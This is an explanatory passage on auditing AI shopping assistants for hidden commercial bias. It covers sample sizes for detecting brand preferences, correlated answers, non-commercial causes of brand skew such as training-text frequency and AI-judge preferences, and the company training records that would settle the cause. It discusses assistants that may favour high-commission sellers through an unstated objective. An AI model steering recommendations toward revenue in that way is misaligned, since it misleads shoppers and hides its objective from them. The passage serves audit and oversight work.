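If the brand name had no effect, a value this large would occur about twice in a thousand tests. The brand's advantage is only three percentage points. With two unrelated sets of questions and a recommendation rate near 50%, the tester would need around 4,400 answers in each set for an 80% chance of detecting it.

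A tester can also vary the commission stated in the question. A change in the recommendation would show that the model responds to commission rates it is given, as the Alibaba researchers' model did with bids. But a model can learn to favour high-commission brands without ever being given a rate, and this test would miss that. To detect it, the tester has to compare how often the model recommends each of many products whose commissions are known from other sources.

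Comparing model versions can strengthen the evidence for an unstated objective. Suppose a seller triples its commission, and the next version of the assistant recommends the seller's headphones 58% of the time instead of 50%. If similar brands with unchanged commissions rose from 50% to 52%, six points of the seller's eight-point rise remain unexplained. The higher commission may explain them, but the seller may also have improved the product or advertised it more widely.

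The version of a model that researchers test may differ from the one people use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) notes that most studies of product recommendations send researchers' own questions through a programming interface, which can bypass the consumer app's system prompt. In the giraffe experiment, adding the prompt from Claude's consumer app often greatly reduced the bias. Testing both versions is useful because a preference that appears only in the app suggests that the source is an instruction or another part of the product, while one that appears in both is more likely to be in the weights.

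### How many answers it takes

Suppose an assistant chooses between two equally good pairs of headphones, and the tester wants to know whether it favours one brand. With names and order balanced, an unbiased assistant would recommend each brand 50% of the time. If the true rate is $p$, the number of independent answers needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

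The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For a rate of 55%, the numerator is about 1.40 and the denominator is 0.05. Squaring their ratio gives about 780 answers, which the tester could round up to 800. With 800, any share above 53.5% or below 46.5% would count as evidence of a preference.

| True recommendation rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|
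| 73% | 35 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

The 73% preference from the earlier commission example would be easy to find. Halving a preference roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it, so a small audit could miss a one-point preference that benefits a company across millions of shoppers. Comparing two versions of an assistant takes more answers than comparing one version with a known 50%. A tester would need almost 1,600 answers from each version to tell 55% from 50%.

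The answers also have to be independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. Suppose a tester asks 80 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The 800 answers then carry as much information as $800/(1 + 9 \times 0.3) \approx 216$ independent ones, and the chance of detecting a 55% preference falls from 80% to about 30%. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) uses 19,200 answers about products sold in Italy, but bases its margins of error on the 80 underlying questions.

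Testing many brands creates false alarms. If no preference exists in any of 40 brand comparisons, a 5% significance threshold will still flag two of them on average. Dividing the threshold by 40 solves this, but raises the number of answers needed to detect a 55% preference to about 1,650 per comparison.

Open questions can expose strong preferences with fewer queries, because any one answer is unlikely to recur by chance. *Distill to Detect* (2026) instructs its auditing agent to ask very short questions, such as "Pick one", and to reset the conversation each time, because earlier messages can hide a subtle bias. After 15 to 20 answers, the agent looks for anything that comes up unusually often. A slight preference between two similar products would rarely stand out in so few answers.

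### Why a skew does not prove a commercial cause

Models favour some brands even when nobody has trained them on sales. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose among ten skincare products that were identical except for their brand names, of which one was real and nine were invented. They recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, whereas random choice would have picked it in about 67. Monaco and colleagues found that a product page ranked lower under an invented brand name than under its real one.

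The most likely source of this advantage is training text. As *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) explains, models recall names roughly in proportion to how often those names appeared in that text. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically that recommendation systems built like language models can turn small differences in frequency into large differences in exposure. If users follow the recommendations and the company trains on the results, the gap can widen. Famous brands may also pay more commission or sell more, so a preference for famous brands can easily look like a preference for revenue.

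Monaco and colleagues found that engines cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and that web search didn't remove this advantage. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) warns that sellers can also write web pages designed to sway AI answers. The assistant's maker would not have trained this commercial influence into the model. In Monaco and colleagues' experiment, however, rewriting a page in this way without changing the facts hardly improved its rank.

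Even a preference that first appears during preference training need not be commercial. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compares the brands that 102 models name with the brands they recommend. The models name Nike as a running shoe brand but recommend Brooks, and the two answers differ in 26 of 42 product categories. In three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers moved the choice towards the recommended brand by 11 to 24 percentage points.

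Parikh searched one of the preference datasets, which had 260,000 pairs, and found only three preferred answers that named the recommended brand first. Parikh suspects that the models learned the preferences of the AI judges that decided which answers were better. If the recommended brands had happened to pay higher commissions, an outsider comparing the versions would have had good reason to conclude, mistakenly, that training on revenue was the likely cause.

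A company's apparent interest is not a reliable guide either. When asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models name Claude 92% of the time, while other companies' models name it 15% of the time. But Google's models recommend Google's search engine and browser less often than competitors' models do.

A tester can rule out some of these explanations by turning web search off and comparing real brands that are equally well known. Using invented brands would also remove the effect of fame, but it would remove any preference the model had learned for a particular company too. If commission still predicted recommendations among the real brands, and the two changed together from one model version to the next, a commercial cause would be plausible, but establishing it would require evidence from inside the AI company.

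### Records that would settle the question

Different records would reveal different ways for a business metric to reach a model:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Reward formulas and their weights | Whether sales, clicks or return visits raised an answer's score |
| Rules for choosing training conversations and preferred answers | Whether the model learned to imitate answers that had sold well |
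| Saved versions from each stage of training | When the preference appeared |
| Results for every launch candidate, including rejected ones | Whether the company chose a version because it earned more |
| A training run without the commercial signal | Whether that signal caused the preference |

The strongest evidence would come from the comparison run, in which the company repeats the relevant stage of training with the same data and settings but no commission in the reward. If the preference disappeared, commission would be the cause. Several runs of each kind would show how much the preference varies by chance. Saved versions and training data alone may not be enough, since Parikh had both and still couldn't say exactly how the models had acquired their preference.

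A comparison run can't detect a preference that came from choosing between finished models. The evidence would be in the test results the company used to choose which model to launch, which might show that it rejected a more accurate candidate because that candidate generated fewer sales. If the company deletes its rejected candidates and their test results, an auditor could find nothing wrong with the reward formula and still be unable to explain why the assistant favours certain products.
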